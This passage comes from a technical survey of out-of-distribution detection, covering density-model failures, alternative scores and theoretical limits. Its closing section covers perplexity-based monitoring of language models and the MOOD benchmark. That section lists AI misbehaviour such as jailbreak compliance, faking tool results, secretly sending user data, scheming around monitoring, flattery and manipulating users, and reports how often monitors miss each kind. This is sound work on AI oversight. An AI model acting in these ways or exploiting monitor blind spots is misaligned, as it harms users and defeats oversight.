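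### Which experiments separate the explanations

These accounts disagree about whether the reference distribution itself gives high density to images of house numbers or only the model does. Supporters of the first view say that such images have high density but lie outside the typical set, which is why they never appear in a sample. On this view, even a perfect model would give them high density. The explanations based on variance, plain backgrounds and coupling layers are compatible with either answer, because they only explain which images get high density.

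Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the typical sequences have about 75 heads. The all-heads sequence isn't among them, although it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability can't justify excluding all heads. In practice, 100 heads would still be suspicious, but only because we know that faulty coins and sensors tend to produce constant output.

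The bottleneck experiment is better evidence. As Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the bottleneck, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing, the familiar data, stayed the same. Models that fit the familiar data equally well can therefore assign different likelihoods to digits.

Both groups also trained models to raise the likelihood of familiar images while lowering that of one unfamiliar set. This allowed a PixelCNN++ to separate clothing from digits with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.097 after ordinary training. Its average log-likelihood on clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. The architecture can therefore represent a model that fits clothing almost as well and also separates it from digits, but ordinary training doesn't produce that model.

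The number of dimensions doesn't explain this on its own either. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, more than half the number of values in the original images. Flows trained on the features of faces or house numbers detected the other datasets almost perfectly. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features was less accurate at detecting house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.73.

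Together, these results suggest that estimation error is the more likely explanation, and that its direction depends on architecture and image statistics. They don't prove that the true density of a house-number image is zero, a claim Zhang and colleagues concede can't be tested. Training a model against digits also requires knowing in advance that digits will appear.

### Scoring both tails

The simplest repair is to apply the two-sided typicality test to single inputs, with the score

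|−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average surprisal of the training inputs. On the rarity scale, one can double the smaller of r and 1 − r, where r is the one-sided rarity. A house number with a one-sided rarity of 0.895 then scores 2.3 bits instead of 0.16. That is an improvement, but still far below a 10-bit threshold, and inputs with high surprisals lose 1 bit.

The two-sided score relies on unfamiliar inputs having surprisals mostly outside the familiar range. When Bomatter and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model with celebrity faces as the unfamiliar images, the surprisals of the two sets overlapped heavily, and those of the faces were more concentrated. The two-sided AUROC was 0.421, worse than chance. In the house-number test, the highest scores mostly went to CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds, whose surprisals are unusually low for familiar images.

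Zhang and colleagues accept two-sided scoring but reject its usual justification. They think that when it works, it does so because it compensates for a known error in the model.

### Dividing by a background model

A likelihood ratio compares the main model p with a second model p₀ that has learned only general background statistics:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x).

A low ratio marks an input as suspicious. Ren and colleagues train p₀ on familiar inputs after randomly replacing some of their values, usually 10% to 20%. The noise destroys most of the distinctive structure but leaves the overall statistics. If both models give the background the same probability, that probability cancels, and the ratio depends only on the distinctive part.

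In a made-up example, two images have 784 pixels each. Under the main model, each background pixel has a surprisal of 0.2 bits, each garment pixel 5 bits, and each digit pixel 7 bits. Under the background model, each background pixel also has a surprisal of 0.2 bits, and any other pixel has 6 bits.

| | Clothing | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Background pixels | 500 | 650 |
| Other pixels | 284 | 134 |
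| Surprisal, main model (bits) | 1,520 | 1,068 |
| Surprisal, background model (bits) | 1,804 | 934 |
| Log-likelihood ratio (bits) | 284 | −134 |

The digit looks more familiar by surprisal alone because it has more background, but it looks less familiar by the ratio because the main model predicts its other pixels worse than the background model does.

How well the background cancels depends on the background model. If training on noisy images raises the surprisal of each background pixel under p₀ by 0.3 bits, the gap between the ratios shrinks from 418 to 373 bits. If the increase is 3 bits per background pixel, the order of the ratios reverses.

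Ren and colleagues report that the ratio clearly outperformed likelihood on images and did best on their DNA benchmark. But they chose the noise level using other unfamiliar inputs. For example, when testing on bacteria discovered after 2016, they tuned it on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They also describe tuning it on simulated unfamiliar inputs. A ratio is the best possible score only when its second model matches the unfamiliar inputs that arrive, and a model of noisy clothing images is at best a rough substitute.

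### Subtracting the compressed size

Serrà and colleagues replace the trained background model with an ordinary compression program. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − c(x),

where d is the number of values in the input and c(x) is the compressed file size in bits per value. A simple image has a low surprisal but also a small file, so subtracting the file size should remove the advantage of simplicity. This needs no second training run or tuning.

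The complexity correction needs a suitable compressor, which may not exist for unusual kinds of data, and it assumes that the compressor responds to complexity in the same way as the model. When Bomatter and colleagues applied the correction to a model of celebrity faces, using PNG as the compressor, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.728 to 0.224.

### Combining several statistics

Density of states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures several properties of each input, such as its log-likelihood, its latent density and the volume correction. For each statistic T_j, it fits a smooth density f_j to the values for familiar inputs, then scores a new input by

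−Σ_j log f_j(T_j(x)).

DoSE treats an input as suspicious if any of its statistics is unusually high or low. This can help when one part of the likelihood is unusual but another part hides it, as with images of house numbers scored by Glow. DoSE adds the statistics' scores as if the statistics were independent, although one of them, the log-likelihood, is the sum of the other two. Like other two-sided methods, it still gives some of its highest scores to familiar images with very high or low likelihoods.

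Another proposal, WAIC, averages the log-likelihood over several models and subtracts the variance, on the theory that likelihoods vary more between models when inputs are unfamiliar. Bomatter and colleagues found that the variance across five flows did not differ consistently between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and WAIC detected house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.332. They suspect that modern flows give more stable likelihoods than the Glow models on which the method first succeeded.

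### Testing the latent noise

Bomatter and colleagues' method, published in May 2026, does not use the likelihood. A continuous flow turns an image into a latent vector of 3,072 values. If the flow is accurate and the image is familiar, these values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A single image therefore supplies a large sample, and one can test whether that sample fits the distribution.

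The method, called Signal in the Noise (SITN), uses two tests:

1. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted latent values with a normal distribution.
2. A frequency analysis looks for repeating patterns. It divides the standard deviation of the power spectrum by its mean, which gives about 1 for independent noise and more if the values are correlated.

SITN ranks each result among the results for familiar images and uses the higher rank as the score. The table gives AUROCs for flows trained on three datasets, with all images at the same resolution.

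| Familiar / unfamiliar | Surprisal | Two-sided | Compressed size | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| House numbers / faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Faces / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
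| Faces / house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN corrects both severe reversals and is never far behind the best method, though the comparison doesn't include a trained background model. Telling faces from CIFAR-10 images remains hard, and earlier successes on that pair may depend heavily on how the images were resized. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC was 0.999 when researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, but 0.502 when they shrank the faces instead.

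On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, SITN had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for two-sided scoring and 0.59 for surprisal. SITN was weakest on changes in contrast (0.60) and on fog (0.64). Surprisal was better than SITN at detecting added Gaussian noise (1.00 compared with 0.91).

SITN still has trouble with plain backgrounds. Large uniform areas remain visible in the latent vector even when the image is familiar, so some CIFAR-10 photographs receive the highest possible score. Kirichenko and colleagues had already seen the edges of both familiar and unfamiliar images in the latents of older flows. A more accurate flow should reduce these false positives, but SITN still gives a high score to any familiar image that the flow fails to turn into noise.

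Calibration still controls the false-alarm rate. Bomatter and colleagues split the calibration set in two, using one half to rank the separate statistics and the other to calibrate the combined score. Their bound for a particular calibration set is loose, allowing a false-alarm rate of up to 15.6% with 5,000 images, a 1% target and 95% confidence. A conformal p-value computed from the second half would keep the average rate at or below 1%.

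### Following an image through a diffusion model

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) also avoids using the likelihood. Its method, DISC, adds increasing amounts of noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. At each noise level, DISC compares the noisy and denoised versions on measures including pixel differences, perceived similarity, structure and texture. It combines the measurements into one vector, and an isolation forest fitted to the vectors of familiar images gives that vector an anomaly score.

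With ImageNet as the familiar data, DISC averaged an AUROC of 0.728 over eight unfamiliar sets. The best of ten established detectors, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 0.653. DISC scored a nearly perfect 0.989 on handwritten digits, but only 0.557 on corrupted ImageNet photographs and 0.507 on mirrored ones. The low score on mirrored photographs is hardly a fault, since they are arguably still familiar. On CIFAR-10, DISC averaged 0.826, slightly below the plain Mahalanobis distance at 0.842.

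DISC is mainly meant to identify the kind of unfamiliar input, so that an operator can discard a corrupted image but perhaps retrain on a new class. Given labelled examples of each kind, a small classifier using DISC's output identified the right kind 62% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 34% with the combined scores of all the established detectors. On CIFAR-10, both were right about 71% of the time.

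DISC needs many passes through a diffusion model for each image, so it is much slower than a single-pass detector. Jaziri and colleagues didn't test it on house numbers or compare it with surprisal, so their results don't show whether it avoids the reversal that Nalisnick and colleagues found.

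## What no detector can guarantee about missed inputs

A better image model might fix the failures on house numbers, but no model can remove every blind spot. If a detector flags a share α > 0 of reference inputs, the inputs that remain after discarding the flagged ones follow a different distribution, because some inputs no longer occur. The detector never flags an input drawn from this new distribution.

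The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies equally to a human inspector and a network trained on millions of unfamiliar examples. It also covers detectors that make random decisions. If the chance of a flag averages α over the reference inputs, some of them must have a chance of at most α, and a distribution containing only such inputs has a detection rate of at most α.

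This example hardly changes the distribution, since it discards only 0.1% of inputs, but the detection rate is also zero for any other distribution confined to unflagged inputs, such as one that produces the same few images over and over. Over a long stream, the lack of alarms becomes noticeable, because a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising no alarm in 6,900 reference inputs. An operator can use this evidence only by also treating too few alarms as a warning.

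### Why no score beats chance everywhere

A lower threshold would catch some of the inputs in this example, but Zhang and colleagues construct unfamiliar distributions for which a score fails at every threshold. Different inputs usually share a score, so one can make some of them more common and others less common without changing how often each score occurs. The scores then have the same distribution for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold and the AUROC is 0.5.

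In one example, the reference distribution is a standard normal in two dimensions, whose density depends only on the distance from the origin. The unfamiliar distribution comes from moving every point onto the diagonal without changing its distance from the origin. A scatter plot would show the difference, but the surprisals have exactly the same distribution in both cases. The two-sided typicality score also fails, because it is calculated from the surprisal.

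The proof requires that different inputs share a score. The theorem would not apply to a score that was unique to each input, but the simpler argument about unflagged inputs still would. Jaziri and colleagues include a version of the theorem with DISC, their method that combines several statistics. Using more statistics makes fewer inputs indistinguishable, but the construction still works wherever different inputs have the same values for all of them.

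Some detectors can still be more useful than others, but a detector that catches more of one kind of input that the reference distribution can produce must either miss more of another kind or raise more false alarms. Suppose detectors A and B have the same false-alarm rate but flag different reference inputs. The inputs that only A flags then have the same total probability under the reference distribution as those that only B flags. If the unfamiliar inputs all come from A's group, A catches all of them and B catches none. If they all come from B's group, the result is the reverse. A detector can avoid this tradeoff only on inputs that the reference distribution never produces, because flagging those causes no false alarms.

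### How the false-alarm rate limits detection

A detector's blind spot matters less if the unfamiliar distribution q must put some probability outside it. But q is also hard to detect when it is close to the reference distribution p.

The total variation distance Δ between p and q limits how far apart their alarm rates can be, so for a single input

detection rate ≤ α + Δ.

Perfect detection without false alarms therefore requires Δ = 1, meaning that p and q share no inputs. Zhang and colleagues use this point to argue against the typical-set explanation of the house-number failures. If the CIFAR-10 distribution could produce house numbers, no detector could perfectly separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

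A limit on the density ratio gives a bound that is often much tighter. If q is nowhere more than C times as dense as p, every set of inputs is at most C times as probable under q as under p. This includes the set of flagged inputs, so

detection rate ≤ Cα.

With C = 10 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, no detector can catch more than 1% of the unfamiliar inputs.

For the road camera whose share of night scenes rises from 5% to 40%, Δ is 0.35 and C is 8. At a threshold of 10 bits, the total variation bound allows a detection rate of up to about 35%, but the density-ratio bound allows only 8/1,024, or 0.78%. Surprisal reaches this limit if the model gives every night scene a lower density than every day scene. No other detector that judges images one at a time could do better at the same false-alarm rate, although the shift is obvious in a hundred images taken together.

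### Why silence does not certify safety

When a detector flags nothing, that shows only that the inputs fall in its unflagged region. It does not show that the deployed system is working under the conditions it was tested for, and the system may fail on part of that region.

Testing can miss such failures because they are rare under the reference distribution. Suppose a million inputs are equally likely and the system fails on 100 of them. The failure rate is 0.01%, so 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of finding no failure. If conditions then change so that only those 100 inputs occur, the system fails every time. The detector never raises an alarm, because all million inputs have a rarity score of 0 bits.

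A rarity score doesn't measure how common a kind of input is, so a small group of inputs can cause failures and still have ordinary surprisals.

A known limit C on the ratio of the new distribution's density to the reference distribution's would also limit how far the failure rate can rise. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% for the reference distribution. If C is 10, the bound for the new distribution is 0.3%. But the absence of an alarm doesn't establish such a limit. In the example with 100 failing inputs, C is 10,000.

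### The best score for a known alternative

Saying more about detection requires specifying which unfamiliar inputs to expect. If they come from a single known distribution q, the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best detector, which flags inputs whose ratio q(x)/p(x) is above a cut-off t. The cut-off is set so that the false-alarm rate equals the permitted rate.

This is because any other detector with the same false-alarm rate must fail to flag some inputs with a ratio above t and instead flag inputs with the same total probability under p but a ratio of at most t. The inputs it misses have a higher total probability under q than their replacements, so its detection rate is lower.

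Surprisal depends only on p, so it is the best score only if the ratio q(x)/p(x) rises whenever p(x) falls. This holds when q is uniform, which is why *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) describes a density threshold as equivalent to assuming that novelties are uniformly distributed. Järve and colleagues derive the more general condition that the ratio must be a function of p(x) alone.

Surprisal is also optimal for some alternatives that are not uniform. If p is a standard normal and q is a normal with the same centre and twice the standard deviation, the ratio q/p is ½e^(3x²/8), which grows with distance from the centre, as surprisal does. If q has half the standard deviation instead, the ratio is highest at the centre, and surprisal flags the inputs where it is lowest.

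When the unfamiliar inputs all lie on one side, surprisal wastes part of its false-alarm rate on the other. In this table, p is a standard normal, q is the same distribution shifted to the right, and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%:

| Shift (standard deviations) | Total variation bound | Best detector for this shift | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 68.4% | 13.8% | 9.8% |
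| 3 | 86.7% | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 81.9% | 76.1% |

The detector designed for a rightward shift is better than surprisal in every row. But if the shift is three standard deviations to the left, that detector detects almost none of the shifted inputs, while surprisal still detects 38.6% of them.

The lemma also explains how a worse model can make a better detector, since its errors may bring its density closer to p/q. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution, so that they knew the true density. They trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples for only 50 epochs. The smaller model gave new samples an average surprisal of 3.67 bits per value, versus 3.45 under the true density. Yet it separated them from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

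### How a change of coordinates reorders the scores

For continuous data, stretching a region lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) shows that this can change which inputs look anomalous even when the model is perfect.

Suppose a factory makes pipes whose radius r, as a fraction of the maximum, has density 2r between 0 and 1. An inspector could equally well record the cross-sectional area, which is proportional to r², or the flow at a fixed pressure, which for smooth flow is proportional to r⁴. Each measurement determines the other two, but they give different rarity scores:

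| Radius | Score from radius (bits) | Score from area (bits) | Score from flow (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.995 | 0.01 | 0 | 6.6 |

The density of the radius rises with the radius, so the narrowest pipes have the lowest density. The areas are spread evenly, so every pipe scores 0 bits. The density of the flow falls as the flow increases, so the widest pipes have the lowest density. All three models are exactly right and keep the false-alarm rate within its limit.

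Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Let p(x) be the original density at x and s(x) the desired density, which must be continuous and stay above some positive number. Their change of coordinates stretches the last coordinate by a factor of p(x)/s(x) and leaves the others alone. This divides the density by the same factor, so the new density is s(x).

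Requiring the data to have a particular distribution doesn't prevent this. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the distribution unchanged. The proof first maps the data to a uniform distribution, then rotates a small region so that the two points change places, with the rotation fading to zero at the region's edge. This rotation preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first step restores the original distribution. Two flows can therefore both turn familiar data into exactly a standard normal distribution but map different inputs near its centre.

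Even in standard coordinates, a density threshold can miss inputs that look anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of 15,625 random pixels, of which nearly all are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white and about one in 10,000 is a certain dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but a density threshold flags only the grey ones, because the near-black colours fill a volume 1,000 times larger than the white colours do, which gives black and white the same density.

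Small distortions add up in high dimensions. Suppose a contrast adjustment stretches each of one image's 3,072 values by 1% more than it stretches another image's. The gap between the two images' surprisals then changes by 44 bits.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data, whether a detector flags an input should not depend on how the input is represented, just as a photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog in any file format. One can reply that people choose representations for good reasons. An engineer who records a pipe's radius instead of its flow may know that faulty pipes tend to be too narrow. This is a fair defence of using density in practice, but the detector's success then depends on the engineer's knowledge as well as on the density.

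By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the density of the radius is optimal if the radii of unfamiliar pipes are uniformly distributed, and a threshold on the density of the flow is optimal if their flows are. Choosing between radius and flow therefore involves an assumption about the unfamiliar pipes. Järve and colleagues hypothesise that there are always coordinates in which the unfamiliar inputs are uniform. That is plausible for a known continuous distribution, but finding the coordinates requires knowing how the unfamiliar inputs are distributed, which a detector does not.

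Le Lan and Dinh think it is more transparent to divide the model's density by an explicit background density. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Someone still has to guess the background distribution, but others can criticise the guess.

Zhang and colleagues object that inputs the reference distribution can never produce have zero density in any coordinates, so no transformation can raise their density. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. The objection holds when the true distribution has regions of zero density, but it rarely helps in practice because most fitted models assign every input a positive density.

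The problem doesn't arise in its original form for discrete data. Renaming outcomes or encrypting them reversibly leaves their probabilities, and therefore their rarity scores, unchanged, but splitting or merging outcomes can change the scores. In the model with outcomes of probability 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, suppose someone records the most common outcome as ten equally likely variants. Each variant has a probability of 1/20, so its rarity score is 1 bit, up from 0. The score of the outcome with probability 1/6 drops from 2.58 bits to 0.58. Le Lan and Dinh name the division of text into tokens and the choice of language as similar arbitrary decisions.

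### Whether more familiar data would be enough

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as learnable if a detector trained only on familiar data approaches the best possible performance as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can come from any pair of distributions, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases such as a choice between detectors that all flag the same inputs. This is because, where the two distributions overlap, the best decision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which cannot be learned from the training data. A detector can avoid all errors on familiar inputs by accepting everything, or all errors on unfamiliar inputs by flagging everything, but it cannot avoid both kinds of error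 when the distributions overlap.

Fang and colleagues show that even when familiar and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap, detection with standard neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, a learner could accept the inputs it has seen and flag all others. Digital images are finite in number, but there are so many that this learner would wrongly flag practically every new photograph of a familiar kind.

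Fang and colleagues also find cases where detection is learnable. If there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each familiar distribution, a single detector is nearly optimal both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

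Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more positive results by relaxing the definition. Uniform learnability requires a sample size, fixed in advance, that is enough for every pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability lets the learner keep collecting familiar inputs until it has enough, and the number may depend on the distribution. The table summarises their results for data in two or more dimensions:

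| What one assumes | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum diameter |
| No overlap, and a density with a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum diameter |
| No overlap, and a convex familiar region | No | No |
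| No overlap, a convex familiar region, and a familiar distribution with a density | Yes | No |

The first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. In the counterexample, every unfamiliar input is the same unknown point between 0 and 1, so a perfect detector needs to flag only that point. But a finite sample of familiar inputs rules out only the points it contains, so the learner must either flag nearly every other point or risk missing the unfamiliar one.

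A known minimum distance τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs solves this problem. The learner draws a ball of radius τ around every training input and flags everything outside the balls. No unfamiliar input can lie inside a ball, so the detector misses none. Its only errors are false alarms, which the learner can measure on fresh familiar inputs. The learner can therefore keep collecting data until the false-alarm rate is low enough, without knowing in advance how long that will take.

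Collecting enough familiar examples may take a very long time. In d dimensions, a ball of radius 10τ has 10ᵈ times the volume of a ball of radius τ. If familiar inputs fill the larger ball evenly, covering most of it takes roughly 10ᵈ examples, which is far too many to collect for 512 features. The method is practical only if familiar inputs occupy a much thinner part of the space. The guarantee also depends on τ, which can't be determined from familiar data.

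### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

If the possible shifts form a known list, an operator can divide the allowed false-alarm rate α among them. With m shifts on the list, the operator runs the best detector for each at a rate of α/m and raises an alarm if any detector does. The total false-alarm rate is at most α. For a four-standard-deviation shift in one of 100 directions and a total rate of 0.1%, each detector runs at 0.001% and catches about 40% of the inputs from its own shift. If the direction were known, a single detector could run at the full 0.1% and would catch 82%.

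Surprisal under a normal distribution is the simplest case of this strategy. It allots half of the false-alarm rate to shifts in each direction, so its detection rates in the earlier table are slightly below the best possible. A detector designed for a list of shifts comes with no guarantee about shifts that are not on the list.

In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) assume instead that the features of familiar inputs follow a mixture of equally weighted Gaussians with a shared covariance, and that the features of unfamiliar inputs follow another Gaussian with the same covariance but a different mean. Their score sums e^(−D²/2) over the classes, where D is the Mahalanobis distance to the class mean, so it is proportional to the density of the mixture.

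The average score of unfamiliar inputs provably approaches zero as their mean moves away from all the class means. The gap between the average familiar and unfamiliar scores is at most half the sum of the Mahalanobis distances between that mean and the class means. These results concern averages, so they don't give a detection rate at a particular threshold. In simulations, detection improved with distance and got worse with more dimensions or more classes.

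Surprisal misses far more shifted inputs in high dimensions. For a single 512-dimensional Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32. Shifting the mean by four standard deviations in one direction adds only 16 to that average, because most of the surprisal comes from the 511 directions in which nothing has changed. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, surprisal then catches about 0.5% of the shifted inputs, compared with 76% in one dimension. A detector designed for a shift in that direction would catch 82% in either case.

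Unlabelled inputs from deployment can reveal which direction matters. Suppose that a share π of them is unfamiliar. Their density is (1 − π)p + πq, and dividing by p gives

(1 − π) + πq(x)/p(x).

This increases with q(x)/p(x), so it ranks inputs in the optimal order under the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A classifier trained to tell the deployment data from data known to be familiar estimates this ranking without labelled unfamiliar inputs. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) build their AdaDetect method around such learned scores in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*. AdaDetect can use any classifier that outputs probabilities, and it controls the expected share of alarms that are false, provided that the familiar inputs are exchangeable.

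Unlabelled data can't show whether the familiar inputs have changed. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, demonstrates this with two situations. Suppose a detector's threshold originally flagged the top 10% of familiar scores, and 14.5% of scores now exceed it. The familiar inputs may have drifted, with no unfamiliar inputs present. Or the familiar inputs may be unchanged, and 5% of the stream may be unfamiliar inputs whose scores are distributed like the familiar top 10%. The overall distribution of scores is the same in both cases.

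An operator who wants to keep the false-alarm rate at 10% even if there has been drift can flag only 10 of those 14.5 percentage points. If the inputs above the threshold include unfamiliar ones, the detector then catches only 10/14.5, or 69%, of them. In general, the limit is

α / (π + α(1 − π)).

If the target false-alarm rate is 0.1% and 5% of inputs are again unfamiliar, a detector can catch at most 2% of them. Labels would remove this limit by showing which of the two situations applies.

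Knowing the maximum share of unfamiliar inputs is enough to control false alarms despite drift. If that maximum is 5%, familiar inputs make up at least 95% of the stream, so flagging no more than 9.5% of the stream keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, apart from sampling error. Balachandran's method estimates the share from the stream, which requires a further assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm. In 1,695 test runs with drift, its false-alarm rate averaged 4.2%, compared with 19.4% for the old threshold. Its median detection rate was about two-thirds of what a threshold set with labels achieved.

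Learning from unlabelled inputs can also make a detector worse. Some detectors store the inputs that look most unfamiliar and compare later inputs with them. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored inputs were actually familiar, and the AUROC fell by an average of 0.163. Balachandran prevented this by testing each input against a fixed set of familiar data before storing it. The test kept the share of wrongly stored inputs below about 11%, but the stored inputs still didn't improve detection.

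## Using surprisal to monitor language models

A language model gives an exact probability for any text, so an operator can use one language model to watch the conversations of another:

1. Collect conversations that represent normal, acceptable use.
2. Train a language model to predict them token by token, including both the user's messages and the replies.
3. Compute the mean surprisal per token of each new conversation.
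4. Set a threshold using familiar conversations kept out of training, as for any other score, and flag new conversations above it.

Most papers report perplexity, the exponential of the mean surprisal in nats. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A text whose tokens average 2 nats has a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens at every step. Perplexity and mean surprisal rank texts identically, so they make equally good detectors. Total surprisal would be a poor choice because it grows with length and would mostly flag long conversations.

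Some direct evidence suggests that perplexity measures unfamiliarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used the OLMo language models, whose training data is public. A statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its short word sequences occurred in that data.

### How averaging hides a local anomaly

If ten tokens in a 1,000-token conversation each have 8 nats more surprisal than usual, the total surprisal rises by 80 nats, but the mean per token rises by only 0.08 nats.

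The chance of detecting this depends on how much mean surprisal varies between familiar conversations. If the surprisals of familiar tokens are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 nats, the mean over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.063 nats, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate detects the anomaly 13% of the time. Real conversations also differ in topic and style. If that alone gives their means a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the detection rate drops to 2%.

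Using the single highest surprisal avoids the dilution, but it doesn't help here. A thousand familiar tokens offer many chances for an extreme value, so the threshold has to be about 23 nats, and the anomalous tokens average only 10. A windowed score works better. It averages every run of δ neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result:

max over i of (1/δ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁ + … + sᵢ₊δ₋₁), where sᵢ is the surprisal of token i.

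*On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) uses this formula to find local anomalies in speech. In the example, with ten-token windows, a threshold of 6 nats keeps the false-alarm rate below 1%, and the window containing the ten anomalous tokens always scores above the threshold.

The windowed score has its own weakness, which is an anomaly spread thinly over the whole text. The table gives detection rates for both cases, without differences in topic or style:

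| Anomaly in 1,000 tokens | Mean | Highest token | Highest ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten neighbouring tokens, 8 extra nats each | 13% | 1.5% | 100% |
| Every token, 0.3 extra nats | 99% | 1.2% | at most 2% |

An operator who doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect can run both the mean and the windowed score, each at half the permitted false-alarm rate. In this example, the two together would catch nearly all anomalies of both kinds.

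*DiFA* (2026), which presents a method for finding abnormal words in a document, describes the same trade-off, in which averaging can dilute rare but decisive tokens and taking the maximum can give too much weight to isolated noise. In *X-SPUR*, Kim and Jeong (2026) used a compromise between the two for network traffic inside cars. They trained a language model on the fields of harmless data packets and scored each group of up to ten packets by the average surprisal of its most surprising 3% or 5% of tokens, which don't have to be adjacent.

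One attack in the tests, which injected fake video frames, hardly changed any single group of packets. Scoring the groups one at a time missed 97% of those affected. Averaging the scores over windows of 63 neighbouring groups reduced the misses to 16%, because the fake frames arrived in bursts. Averaging over 127 groups made detection worse overall. Averaging therefore helps until the window becomes longer than the anomaly.

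### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of perplexity as a safety monitor. It examines whether monitors catch kinds of misbehaviour that nobody foresaw. This is hard to test with existing safety classifiers because their training data already covers most known kinds. The paper's benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), therefore includes a restricted training set, which the researchers used to train their own monitors.

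The training set has about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus general examples of instruction following. It leaves out seven kinds of misbehaviour, which appear only in the tests:

- complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training
- pretending that a missing tool exists or that a failed tool call succeeded
- using tools in secret, for example to send a user's data to a third party
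- writing insecure code
- scheming, in which the model's reasoning mentions that it may be under test and plans around the monitoring
- extreme flattery
- trying to control the user.

The main monitor is a safety classifier, a language model fine-tuned to output the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues added one or two detectors of unfamiliar inputs to it. One detector measures the conversation's perplexity under a model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's internal activations, which is equivalent to surprisal under a Gaussian. The combined score is the classifier's score plus a weighted detector score. They chose the largest weight that didn't reduce detection of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the weight didn't depend on the seven unforeseen kinds.

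They set every threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind. With monitors built on the language model Gemma 2 9B, the detection rates were:

| Kind of conversation | Classifier | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
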